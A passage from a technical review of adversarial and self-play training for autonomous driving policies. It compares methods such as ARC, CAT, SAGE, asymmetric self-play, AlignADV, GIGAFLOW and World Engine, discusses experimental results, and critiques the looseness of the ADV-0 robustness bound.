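where L_A is the loss that the adversary is trying to minimise, so the first term rewards the policy for making the adversary fail. The second term is the distillation loss. At each step, the program asks what the original policy would have done in the same situation, which gives the action a₀, and penalises the new policy's action a for differing from it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

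In ordinary traffic, departing from the original policy brings little benefit, so the new policy mostly matches it. When a crash is close, braking harder can reduce the adversary's success enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from the original. A developer therefore doesn't have to label situations as ordinary or dangerous.

Kuutti and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each finished policy for 2,500 episodes and counted the collisions, averaged over five runs.

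| Training | Average gap in ordinary driving | Collisions in ordinary driving | Collisions with new adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2.0 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation loss | 21.1 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 3.3 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 adversaries that keep learning | 2.0 s | 0 | 78 |

The last policy had about 90% fewer collisions with new adversaries than the original, and it drove just as well in ordinary traffic. Robustness to a traffic adversary therefore does not always make ordinary driving worse.

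The same table supports the argument about learning one opponent's habits. With the distillation loss in place, training against one fixed adversary produced a policy that crashed in nearly every episode against new ones. Even training against an adversary that kept learning left the policy more vulnerable than before. Adding adversaries helped only up to a point, and with 50 collisions rose to 320, perhaps because Kuutti and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so each adversary got less of it.

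The task was very narrow, though, because the policy only followed one car in simulation and never had to steer. The new adversaries had the same limits as the old ones. The distillation loss also preserves the original policy's behavior, so it is only as good as that policy's ordinary driving.

### Unavoidable crashes and timid driving

Sceptics also worry about scenes where a crash is unavoidable. If a car swerves into the policy's car from the next lane, braking, steering and carrying on may all receive the same penalty, so the policy learns nothing about how to escape. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes make the policy drive too conservatively.

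The policy that kept a 21-second gap is an extreme example of timidity. It stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car ahead, and no adversary could make it crash. Kuutti and colleagues had limited the adversary's speed and braking so that every collision was avoidable. Timidity can therefore arise even when training includes no unavoidable crashes. In this case, training encouraged the policy to avoid the adversary but not to make progress.

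Nie and colleagues looked for timidity in recorded scenes with no adversary.

| Training traffic | Crashes | Route completed | Average speed (simulator's units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 23% | 72% | 9.0 |
| Hand-written attacks | 13% | 63% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 7.2 |
| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 9.3 |

The policy trained on hand-written attacks crashed least, but it drove a third more slowly and completed less of its route. Training with CAT had a similar but milder effect. The policy trained with SAGE crashed less than the one trained without an adversary and drove slightly faster. Nie and colleagues also made SAGE's attacks harsher and more frequent as training went on, so the gradual schedule may explain part of the improvement.

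Other experiments with CAT do not show the same loss. Mei and colleagues found that it cut the crash rate in normal scenes from 18.7% to 16.0% and raised route completion from 73.7% to 75.7%. In the original CAT experiments, route completion hardly changed. The disagreement is a little surprising, since all three experiments used recorded Waymo scenes and the Mei and SAGE teams share some researchers. Whether training causes timidity seems to depend on its details, so claims that it always or never does are hard to support.

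### An invented example of over-braking

A policy can also be too cautious without driving slowly, if it brakes hard for dangers that aren't there. The following invented numbers illustrate how an adversarial test can favour the more dangerous policy.

Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once every 10,000 kilometres. Policy A crashes in 10% of them. Policy B, trained against an adversary, crashes in only 2%, so it looks five times safer in the adversarial test. But B also brakes hard for no reason once every 10 kilometres, and the car behind hits it in one of every 10,000 such stops.

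| Per million kilometres | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes in those cut-ins | 10 | 2 |
| Needless hard stops | 0 | 100,000 |
| Crashes from needless stops | 0 | 10 |
| Total crashes | 10 | 12 |

B has 20% more crashes than A. The extra crashes don't show up in the adversarial test because it contains only dangerous cut-ins, and they come from needless stops when there is no danger. Each needless stop is very unlikely to cause a crash, but there are 1,000 of them for every dangerous cut-in.

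The result depends on how often B brakes needlessly. If it did so every 12.5 kilometres, the two policies would have the same number of crashes. At once every 100 kilometres, B would have three crashes to A's ten and would be the better choice. Severity matters too, since being hit from behind after a hard stop may injure fewer people than a side impact at speed.

### What data could refute

Most of the sceptics' case is empirical. Researchers can test whether a policy has merely learned one opponent's habits by freezing it and training new adversaries, preferably of a different design, against it. If the policy still rarely crashes, the sceptics' argument fails for that policy. Kuutti and colleagues did the easier version of this test, with new adversaries of the same design.

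The claim about ordinary performance is just as easy to test if researchers count needless braking as well as crashes and completed routes. None of the driving experiments described here reports needless hard stops separately, so a policy like B could have done well in them. Testing whether unavoidable crashes cause timidity requires two training runs that differ only in whether they include such crashes.

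The argument about simulator errors is harder to refute. Engineers can check a particular attack by re-enacting it with physical cars, but even many successful checks would not prove that the simulator has no other errors for an adversary to find. The possibility of such errors is a good reason to test on real roads, but it is not evidence that a particular policy will fail there.

The over-braking example is arithmetic, so data can only test whether its rates are realistic. The hardest rate to measure in simulation would be how often the car behind fails to stop. Log replay would overstate this rate, and reactive simulated cars might understate it if they brake more reliably than human drivers.

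## The view that scenarios should be realistic and solvable rather than worst-case

A third group of researchers agrees with the optimists that a driving policy needs practice in dangerous situations, but doubts that a worst-case adversary is the best way to provide it. They think how well the training carries over to real roads depends less on how hard the adversary attacks than on whether its scenarios could happen and whether a good driver could survive them.

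These researchers share the sceptics' concern about impossible manoeuvres and unavoidable crashes. Leaving both out of training should help the policy learn more from each hour and make it less likely to become overly cautious.

It is hard to decide which scenarios are solvable. If the judge is a mediocre driver, it will reject scenarios that a better one could survive. Some crashes on real roads are also unavoidable, but braking hard still reduces the force of the impact. A policy that never practises unavoidable crashes might not learn to brake hard in them. The experiments below count crashes but do not measure their severity.

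### A teacher that has to pass its own test

At the self-driving company Waabi, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built solvability into the adversary's reward. They trained two policies together, a teacher and a student, and ran each scene twice. In one run, the teacher controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash. In the other, the teacher controls every car and has to get through without a collision. The teacher maximises

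(student's crashes) − (crashes when the teacher drives every car) + β × (realism of both runs)

Realism is how closely the cars follow the recorded drive, and β sets how much it counts. The student is rewarded for avoiding crashes and for driving realistically.

Leaving realism aside, in a scene with two cars, one of them the student's, the teacher scores 1 only if the student crashes and the teacher does not. If nobody crashes in either run, the teacher scores 0. If both runs end in a crash, the student's car adds 1 but both cars in the teacher's own run count against it, so the teacher scores 1 − 2 = −1. CAT's scoring rule has no such penalty, so an unavoidable crash can rank as high as an avoidable one.

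A teacher that drives every car can exploit the reward by attacking the student in one run and attacking itself less harshly in the other. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues made the attacking cars repeat the same moves in both runs and had a separate part of the teacher, with no inside knowledge of the attack, drive the cars under threat.

They also prove that, if teacher and student reach an equilibrium, the student fails a solvable scene only when every way of surviving it is much less realistic than the crash. Like the proof for ADV-0, this one assumes an ideal case in which the networks can represent any policy and training reaches the equilibrium.

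The policies were trained on recorded motorway traffic, then tested in ordinary motorway scenes and in more than 100 dangerous ones that engineers had designed by hand, with aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking. In the dangerous scenes, the student's collision rate was 8.2%, compared with 12.7% for a policy trained with KING, an adversarial method, and 40.4% for one that only imitated human drivers. In ordinary scenes, the rates were 0%, 1.4% and 1.9%, respectively.

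They also removed parts of the teacher's reward to find out which ones mattered.

| Terms in the teacher's reward, besides causing crashes | Collisions in ordinary scenes | Collisions in dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48% | 16.37% |
| Solvability | 2.33% | 18.62% |
| Realism | 1.75% | 2.14% |
| Solvability and realism | 0.00% | 8.78% |

A student trained by a realistic teacher without the solvability term had only a quarter as many collisions in the dangerous scenes as the student trained with the full method. But the first student also crashed in ordinary traffic, where Zhang and colleagues at Waabi observed unnecessary, extreme evasive manoeuvres. On real roads, those extra crashes would probably outweigh the gain in emergencies, as in the invented example of over-braking.

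In the table, solvability made almost no difference without realism. Realism seems to matter more than solvability for surviving danger, since dropping realism from the full reward doubled the collision rate in the dangerous scenes.

The trained teacher also produced useful scenes for driving systems it had not encountered in training. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two complete systems that drive from simulated LiDAR. One tracks individual objects, and the other predicts which patches of road will be occupied.

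| Training data | Collisions in dangerous scenes, object-tracking system | Collisions in dangerous scenes, occupancy system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded motorway traffic | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Adversarial scenes (KING) | 6.2% | 50.9% |
| Scenes from the teacher | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The occupancy system improved, but after training on the teacher's scenes it covered 35% less distance in ordinary motorway driving than after training on recorded traffic. Training on solvable scenes can therefore still make a system drive too cautiously. Training directly on the hand-designed dangerous scenes slowed this system just as much, so the cause may be the system rather than the teacher.

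### Choosing scenes the policy can learn from

Mei and colleagues modified a generator like CAT's to produce fewer unsolvable scenes. Their method, AlignADV, starts with 32 candidate paths for the attacking car. A rule-based driver that knows exactly where every other car will go drives against each path in simulation. A path counts as solvable if this driver avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its route. AlignADV pairs solvable paths with unsolvable ones and trains the generator to favor the solvable path, using the same pairwise technique as ADV-0.

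This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with the average shortest time to collision staying at 0.58 seconds.

Only about 4% of the candidate paths were unsolvable before CAT chose among them, fewer than sceptics might expect. The share in actual training was probably higher, because CAT picks the candidates most likely to cause a crash. The test is also lenient because the rule-based driver knows the future. It can brake for a swerve that has not started, whereas a policy that sees only the present may have no reason to brake until it is too late.

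The other half of AlignADV selects the scenes on which the policy trains. Mei and colleagues record how the current policy steers and accelerates in 149 standard situations, which they call its behavioural fingerprint. A second network combines this fingerprint with the policy's responses at key moments of a given scene to estimate the probability p that the policy will succeed. Scenes are then selected in proportion to 1 − p, so one with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. The network's predictions are about 73% accurate overall, but in the tenth of cases with the highest predicted probability of failure, they were correct 88.5% of the time.

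They trained policies on 382 recorded Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others, in both normal and adversarial versions.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, normal | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.65% | 40.31% | 73.69% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 35.77% | 75.73% | 67.68% |
| Solvable scenes, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 77.84% | 70.10% |
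| Solvable scenes, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% | 31.37% | 79.30% | 71.66% |

The full method also learned faster than CAT. It took 564,274 simulation steps to bring the crash rate in normal scenes below 16%, 40.6% fewer than CAT's 950,002. In adversarial scenes, it took 30.9% fewer steps to bring the rate below 36%. These counts cover only the policy's own training. Before that starts, the method requires two trained expert policies and a collection of earlier runs from which the second network can learn to predict failures.

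The results support solvability less strongly than they first appear to. When scenes were chosen at random, using solvable ones cut the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.16 percentage points, or about one test scene in 98, and the rate varied by more than that between training runs. Choosing scenes by predicted failure cut it by another three points by targeting the policy's current weaknesses, as the optimists recommend. The targeting has to be accurate, since choosing scenes by a fixed measure of difficulty, or by how the policy had done in them before, gave crash rates of 14.70% and 14.85%, no better than choosing at random.

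### GIGAFLOW and robustness without an adversary

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses no dedicated adversary. In GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, a single network controls every car, lorry, bicycle and pedestrian, with up to 150 road users in one world. The network learns by self-play, which means it improves by interacting with copies of itself.

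In self-play, copies that all have the same rewards learn to cooperate, and the traffic can become too uneventful to provide useful practice. GIGAFLOW avoids this by giving each copy its own random reward weights. Some copies drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. Each copy receives only its own weights, so it has to be ready for bad driving from any of the others. The danger comes from drivers pursuing their own goals rather than from an attack, as it usually does on real roads.

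A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Most of that driving was uneventful too, so the program discards up to 80% of the samples, those in which the policy's action turned out about as well as expected. This keeps uneventful driving from dominating the training and is a practical answer to Liu and Feng's curse of rarity.

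Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks it had not trained on. CARLA uses hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax are built from recorded drives. The policy beat the best specialised policy on each benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The developers reviewed these themselves and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping.

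In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the developers blamed none of them on the policy. Two happened because another car ran a red light. This is one of the rare dangers that people would want the policy to handle, even if it may not be legally at fault.

These are good results for a policy that never trained on human driving, but they are weaker evidence about human traffic than the word "recorded" suggests. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars' speeds came from versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The policy therefore faced real road layouts and starting positions, but not real drivers' reactions. The scenes also lasted only 8 to 14 seconds, and most were not chosen for being dangerous.

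The best-known figure from this work is that the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, all driven in the GIGAFLOW simulator. For this test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances and set every driver to put safety first, so the policy shared the road with careful copies of itself. They note for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures measure such different things that we can learn very little from comparing them. They also state that nobody should make claims about self-play policies in the physical world before work on transferring them from simulation.

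Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with much smaller networks and a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the result. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW's scored between 92 and 99. The policy that was better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's did. It lost most of its points by leaving the route, getting stuck, and disobeying traffic lights and stop signs.

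Some of its failures are typical of self-play. In about 16% of the red-light violations inspected, the car had driven around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the simulator penalised only crossing the line. In other cases, the car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both stopped, and neither gave way. Two copies of the policy might have resolved this, but CARLA's cars follow different rules.

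The Tartu policies also made no real progress in CARLA until the researchers varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the network the settings. Training among varied drivers had not prepared the policies for a car that handled differently. Since this problem arose between two simulators, it could easily arise when policies move from a simulator to a real road.

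A policy trained only with copies of itself may also develop habits that confuse people. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents a method for keeping self-play close to human driving, calls this one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Even a small amount of human driving data seems to help when training is otherwise limited. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests, and adding 30 minutes of human driving cut that to 16.8%. But using 10,000 maps and no human data cut it to 3.2%, so variety helped much more. The other cars in these tests followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the figures don't show whether people would find the policies easy to drive among.

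### World Engine's four steps

GIGAFLOW invents its traffic from nothing. *World Engine* (2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from recorded scenes that the policy gets wrong.

The developers train a base policy to imitate human drivers, working from camera images. They then run it through its training scenes in a simple simulator with log replay, and keep the scenes where it hits something or leaves the road. In the nuPlan experiments, this left 5,340 scenes, about a tenth of the total. Some may be false alarms caused by log replay.

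The next step is to rebuild each scene so that the policy can drive through it differently. The developers use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until they reproduce the original camera images. Moving objects get their own blobs, separate from the background, so the program can move a car. It can also show the street from viewpoints the original camera never had.

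A diffusion model then varies the traffic. It starts with random noise in place of the other cars' paths and removes the noise in stages until the paths resemble those in recorded driving. The developers steer it in two ways. One moves each nearby car's destination by less than a metre, which gives a slightly different version of the same scene. The other sends one of the three or so nearest cars to almost the same spot the policy's car is heading for. This second method is a mild form of attack, because nothing trains it against the policy. The program rejects a scene if a car leaves the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.

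Finally, the policy practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning, mixed with ordinary recorded driving. It maximises

E[ R − λ × Σₜ KL(π(oₜ) ‖ π₀(oₜ)) ]

where R is the total reward for a drive, oₜ is what the cameras show at time t, π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy. The second term is a penalty for leaving the base policy, and λ sets its strength. This penalty does much the same job as the distillation loss in ARC.

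The reward at each step is

(no collision at fault) × (on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × safe time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. Hitting a moving car or leaving the road makes the whole product zero. A car that sits still in a safe place makes no progress but can still earn the other two terms, for a reward of 7/12, or about 0.58. If driving on earns the full reward when it succeeds and nothing when it ends in a crash, it is better than stopping only when the chance of success is above about 58%. Stopping can therefore be quite a good strategy in a dangerous scene.

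### The nuPlan comparison

The developers compared seven versions of the policy on 288 rare scenes from a separate part of nuPlan. They chose scenes where a base policy was likely to fail and rebuilt them in World Engine's own simulator, with other cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. A policy succeeded if it got through four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The scores below use nearly the same formula as the reward, multiplied by 100. "Fixed" means the policy planned a path against a recording instead of driving in a closed loop.

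| Training after the base policy | Common scenes, fixed: score | Rare scenes, fixed: score | Rare scenes, closed loop: success | Rare scenes, closed loop: progress | Rare scenes, closed loop: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation of humans in rare logs | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on common logs | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
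| Reinforcement learning on rare logs | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Interactive rare scenes, no traffic model | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full World Engine method | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Imitating what human drivers did in the rare scenes barely changed the success rate. Reinforcement learning on common logs lowered it by four points even though the policy got better at common scenes, so more practice at ordinary driving evidently does not fix rare failures.

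Reinforcement learning on the rare logs raised the fixed score on rare scenes by 12 points without changing the success rate. The policy had learned to plan better paths against a recording, but the benefit disappeared when its actions affected what happened next.

With synthetic replays, the policy practised in the rebuilt scenes but with replayed behaviour instead of interactive driving. Its success rate jumped to 87.20%, and the full method did better by only about five scenes in 288. But its progress fell to 32.49, 30% below the base policy, and it was the only version to score worse than the base policy on common scenes.

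A policy can pass a pass-or-fail test either by steering around a hazard or by braking and waiting for the four seconds to run out. The closed-loop score, which includes progress, is only about two points higher for the synthetic replays than for the base policy. The fixed score on rare scenes is even more misleading, because it ranks the synthetic replays first. A developer who looked only at success could easily have chosen a policy that drives worse most of the time.

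Interactive practice without the traffic model had nearly the opposite effect, producing the most progress of any version but a modest gain in success. Adding the traffic model raised success by another 11 points but reduced progress by nine. So some of the full method's safety also came from more cautious driving. But it still made slightly more progress than the base policy, so slower driving can't explain its overall 15-point gain in success.

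The comparison supports training on realistic, varied and interactive scenes but does not show that such scenes are better than worst-case ones, because none of the seven versions was trained against a learned adversary. Training and testing also used the same simulator and most of the same scoring formula. *World Engine* reports further tests on Huawei's production driving system and on the road, but only the nuPlan experiments separate the effects of the different kinds of training.

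### Failures that nobody recorded

Mining logs can't find a kind of failure that the logs don't contain, as World Engine's developers concede. If no car in the fleet has met a certain road layout or kind of behaviour, the method has no scene to rebuild. A mattress in the lane, for example, will not appear unless a camera has filmed one. Varying the traffic helps only a little, because it gives the recorded road users new paths without adding new kinds of road user.

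The developers suggest adversarial search as one way to go beyond the logs, which would bring back part of what this view was meant to replace. They also acknowledge that the rebuilt images get worse as the policy's car moves away from the recorded path, and that the traffic model is less faithful for pedestrians and cyclists. An emergency swerve is therefore likely to take the car where the images are least accurate.

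Repeating the process might uncover new failures as the policy improves, just as an adversary keeps changing its attack. The developers tried several rounds with their nuPlan policy, but this tended to make it unstable, perhaps because the network was too small.

AlignADV has the same limitation, since its scenes also start from recordings. GIGAFLOW does not depend on logs, but its world contains only what its developers put there. It represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a policy trained in it would encounter the mattress as a small parked car.

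## Whether the real long tail lies within what the generator can produce

A driving policy can practise only on the traffic that some generator produces. The optimists' argument therefore needs the dangers of real roads to lie inside F, the set of realistic traffic from which the adversary chooses. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tries to connect the two with a theorem about ADV-0, which puts a lower bound on the policy's average return on real roads:

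J(π, road) ≥ J(π, adversary) − [γ × Vmax × √2 / (1 − γ)] × √KL

Here J(π, road) is the policy's average return in real traffic, and J(π, adversary) is its average return in the adversary's traffic. Vmax is the largest absolute value a return can have. KL is the divergence of the adversary from the traffic prior, averaged over scenes. If the bound holds and the adversary stays close enough to the prior, a policy that does well against the adversary can't do much worse on the road.

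### How the proof works

The proof compares the same policy in two kinds of traffic, A and B. Let V_B(s) be the score that the policy can expect from situation s onwards in traffic B. Then

J(π, A) − J(π, B) = γ × Σₜ γᵗ × E[V_B(next situation in A) − V_B(next situation in B)]

As the policy drives in traffic A, each step contributes the difference in expected score between what happens next in A and what would have happened next in B. If a tight cut-in is two percentage points more likely in B and lowers the policy's expected score by 30 points, that step contributes 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points before discounting.

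The next part of the proof limits how much one step can contribute. It uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Two situations can differ in value by at most 2 × Vmax, so one step contributes at most 2 × Vmax × TV. The discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), which makes the total at most

2 × γ × Vmax × TV / (1 − γ)

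ADV-0 penalises KL divergence rather than TV, but by Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). For instance, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a TV of at most 0.1. Replacing TV with √(KL/2) changes the factor of 2 to √2 and gives the penalty in the bound.

### Where the road drops out

If A is real traffic and B is the adversary's traffic, the total variation (TV) term is the distance between the two. The final bound replaces this term with the divergence between the adversary and the traffic prior. That substitution relies on the assumption that the prior, which was trained on a large set of Waymo's recordings, closely approximates real traffic.

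Without that assumption, the triangle inequality applies:

TV(road, adversary) ≤ TV(road, prior) + TV(prior, adversary)

The penalty then gains a second term for the total variation (TV) distance between the road and the prior. With γ at 0.99, this term is 198 × Vmax × TV(road, prior). A TV of 0.001 would add about 0.2 × Vmax to the penalty, and a TV of 0.01 would add about 2 × Vmax, which is the whole range of possible returns.

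Nobody seems to have measured this distance in the tail. It would be hard, because recordings contain too few rare events to show how often each kind happens.

Even accuracy on recorded driving would not be enough. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound of this kind with two sources of error: the model's error on the data it learned from, and the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. For example, a policy that brakes earlier than the cars in Waymo's motion recordings would provoke reactions from human drivers that the recordings rarely contain.

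The theorem gives a reason to keep an adversary close to the prior, but its assumption that the prior matches the road also makes the adversary unnecessary. Under that assumption, the policy's return in the prior's own traffic equals its return on real roads, and a developer could measure it in the simulator with no adversary or penalty.

### The size of the penalty

With ADV-0's γ of 0.99, the penalty is about 140 × Vmax × √KL. Since returns lie between −Vmax and Vmax, the bound is empty once the penalty reaches 2 × Vmax. This happens at a KL of about 0.0002 nats. (Counting only the 90 steps of a nine-second scene would lower the 140 to about 83, which doesn't change much.)

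An adversary that stayed within 0.0002 nats would be very weak. It could raise the frequency of an event from one scene in 100,000 to about one in 8,000. A full training run covers roughly 11,000 scenes, so the policy would encounter the event only once or twice.

The paper's figures on training stability include a "KL drift" of 0.27 for the full method. The paper doesn't define this term, and it is probably not the KL divergence between generator and prior that appears in the bound. That divergence should be zero for CAT and for ADV-0 without generator training, since neither changes its generator, yet the same table lists drifts of 0.11 and 0.18 for them. The drift may reflect the choice among candidate paths, or it may measure changes in the driving policy.

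If 0.27 were the right quantity, the penalty would be about 73 × Vmax. Even with Vmax as low as 50, which is close to the average return in the tests, the penalty would be more than 3,600 points, compared with ten for a crash.

The paper also gives what it calls a safety certificate, a similar bound on the total cost of safety violations. If each violation has a cost of one, the penalty in this bound is about 14,000 × √KL. The total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the certificate guarantees nothing once the KL divergence is above roughly 0.00005 nats.

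Part of the trouble is a known weakness in this family of results, called simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to the usual proof, which, when adding up errors, lets the two worlds diverge by the same amount at every step, even after they have nothing left in common.

They illustrate the true worst case with a very simple world where a policy earns one point per step forever, which is worth 100 points when γ is 0.99. In a second world, each step also has some chance of moving the policy permanently into a state that gives no points, much like a crash. If the chance is 1%, the policy loses about 50 points, and the usual lemma limits the loss to 99. If the chance is 10%, the policy loses about 91 points, but the lemma's limit is 990, nearly ten times the 100 points available.

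Lobel and Parr prove a bound that matches these true losses exactly. Using it would not make ADV-0's bound useful, though, because at 0.27 nats Lobel and Parr's bound still allows the policy to lose 97% of the possible range.

A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound, without the factor of 99 that came from adding up the steps. ADV-0 samples the other car's path once, before the scene starts, and the car then follows that path whatever the policy does. The policy's return in the adversary's traffic is therefore an average over paths. Changing the probabilities of the paths can change this average by at most 2 × Vmax × TV, which is at most √2 × Vmax × √KL.

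The table compares the two penalties in multiples of Vmax. A penalty of 2 or more makes the bound vacuous. The temperature rows use the earlier example with three candidate paths.

| Adversary | KL from the prior (nats) | Published penalty | Penalty with one draw per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the published bound's limit | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Three-path example, temperature 1 | 0.009 | 13 | 0.13 |
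| Reported "KL drift", if it is the right quantity | 0.27 | 73 | 0.73 |
| Three-path example, temperature 0.1 | 4.4 | 294 | 3.0 |

So the published penalty is large mostly because the proof is loose, and a tighter proof could give a modest guarantee against a mild adversary. That guarantee would cover only traffic generated by the prior, and would still lack a term for the real road, where drivers respond to the policy from moment to moment and small errors in the prior can build up over many steps.

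### Average closeness and rare events

Suppose someone measured the total variation (TV) distance between the prior and the distribution of real scenes and found it was only 0.001. The prior would then be excellent for estimating how often common events occur. If 5% of real scenes contained a lane change, the prior would put the figure between 4.9% and 5.1%.

If an event has a probability of 0.00001, the same distance allows the prior's probability for it to be anything from zero to about 0.001, which is 100 times too high. With nine-second scenes, such an event happens once every 250 hours of driving. A thousand cars that each drove ten hours a day would meet it about 40 times a day, and a policy trained with this prior might never have practised it.

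ADV-0's design gives some situations zero probability. The generator changes the path of one vehicle, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. Two cars closing in from both sides, or a dog running into the road, can appear only if the recording already contains them.

Even an ideal adversary only reweights the paths that the prior allows. At a temperature of 5, an event that had a prior probability of 0.00001 and lowered the policy's return by 55 points would appear in about 37% of its scenes. But the adversary would never generate an event with a prior probability of zero, whatever the temperature and however badly the policy handled that event.

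The bound does not guarantee good performance in a rare event, even when the prior gives that event the right probability. Measuring performance in the event means restricting the prior to scenes that contain it. For an event with probability 0.00001, this makes each of those scenes 100,000 times as likely, so the divergence is −ln(0.00001), or about 11.5 nats. The published penalty would be about 475 × Vmax, and the simpler one 4.8 × Vmax. A sharper inequality would not help, because the restricted traffic and the ordinary traffic hardly overlap. A policy could crash every time the event occurred with almost no change in its average return.

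The best argument for ADV-0's approach is that giving the policy practice with rare events requires much less divergence from the prior than proving it is robust to them. An adversary only 0.27 nats from the prior could show the policy a one-in-100,000 event in nearly 4% of scenes, thousands of times the usual rate, if the divergence were concentrated on that event.

A set of 32 candidate paths drawn from the prior would almost never include such a rare event. Training the generator raised the share of adversarial scenes that fell into rare groups of paths from 14% to 25%, and the share with a critically short time to collision from 54% to 69%. However, the rare groups come from Waymo's recordings, so these figures don't measure kinds of events that the recordings lack.

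### The developers' reply

The ADV-0 paper anticipates much of this. It describes the bound as a motivation for the training objective, which the implementation only approximates. It calls the assumption about the prior strong, but argues that any simulation built from data needs it. It also limits the guarantee to rare but plausible events.

This is a reasonable limit for a theorem, since a traffic generator shouldn't be expected to produce a mattress. But "plausible" here means plausible according to the prior, and a predictor can give almost no probability to something that people do every day somewhere, such as reversing along a motorway after missing an exit. Whether such an event counts as an anomaly depends on the training data, but the policy will encounter it either way.

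*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proposes a broader reading, in which "road" means any traffic within a fixed KL distance of the prior, including traffic made up of real critical events. Because such traffic differs from the prior by definition, the proof needs a term for the difference under this reading too, but it has none.

Training on generated traffic also doesn't always need an accurate prior. The max-min argument requires only coverage, meaning that the real danger is somewhere in the set the adversary searches. A prior could misjudge how often drivers run red lights by a factor of 50 and still be useful, as long as the adversary can find a car that runs one.

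Coverage is easier to test than accuracy. Researchers could take recorded near misses that were absent from the prior's training data and check whether the generator ever produces a path close to the one the other driver took. The ADV-0 experiments report how likely the generated paths are under the prior, but not how likely recorded dangerous paths are. A failed test would identify a gap that developers could fix. Repeated successes would support the optimists, but only for the kinds of event in the recordings.

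### Distributionally robust optimisation

A more established body of theory relies on coverage from the start. Distributionally robust optimisation defines a set of possible worlds around a nominal model, such as a simulator, and looks for the policy with the best worst case over the whole set. In reinforcement learning, the set is often a KL ball. For each situation and action, *DR-SAC* (2025) defines it as

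{ p : KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ δ }

where p₀ is the nominal distribution of what happens next, p is an alternative, and δ is the radius. As with F, the guarantee covers the real world if it lies in the ball, and there is no penalty to subtract.

The theory gives no method for choosing a ball that contains the real world. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024) notes that the true set is often unknown or ill-defined, and presents the KL ball as a common choice for that reason. The KL ball is convenient, but it adds no information about rare events to what is already in the model at its centre.

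A KL ball also has the same limitation as ADV-0's adversary. If the nominal model gives an event zero probability, any model that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away, so no finite radius includes it. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) avoids the problem by assuming that the nominal model gives every outcome a positive probability. That assumption seems reasonable for random disturbances to a robot's joints, but less so for a generator that moves only one car.

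Making the ball bigger may also make the policy as overcautious as the sceptics fear. To include traffic concentrated on a one-in-100,000 event, the radius must be 11.5 nats per scene, or about 0.13 nats per step if the change is spread evenly over 90 steps. The same ball includes traffic concentrated on any other event that is equally likely under the prior. Some of those events will be the predictor's mistakes, and the policy would have to handle them too.

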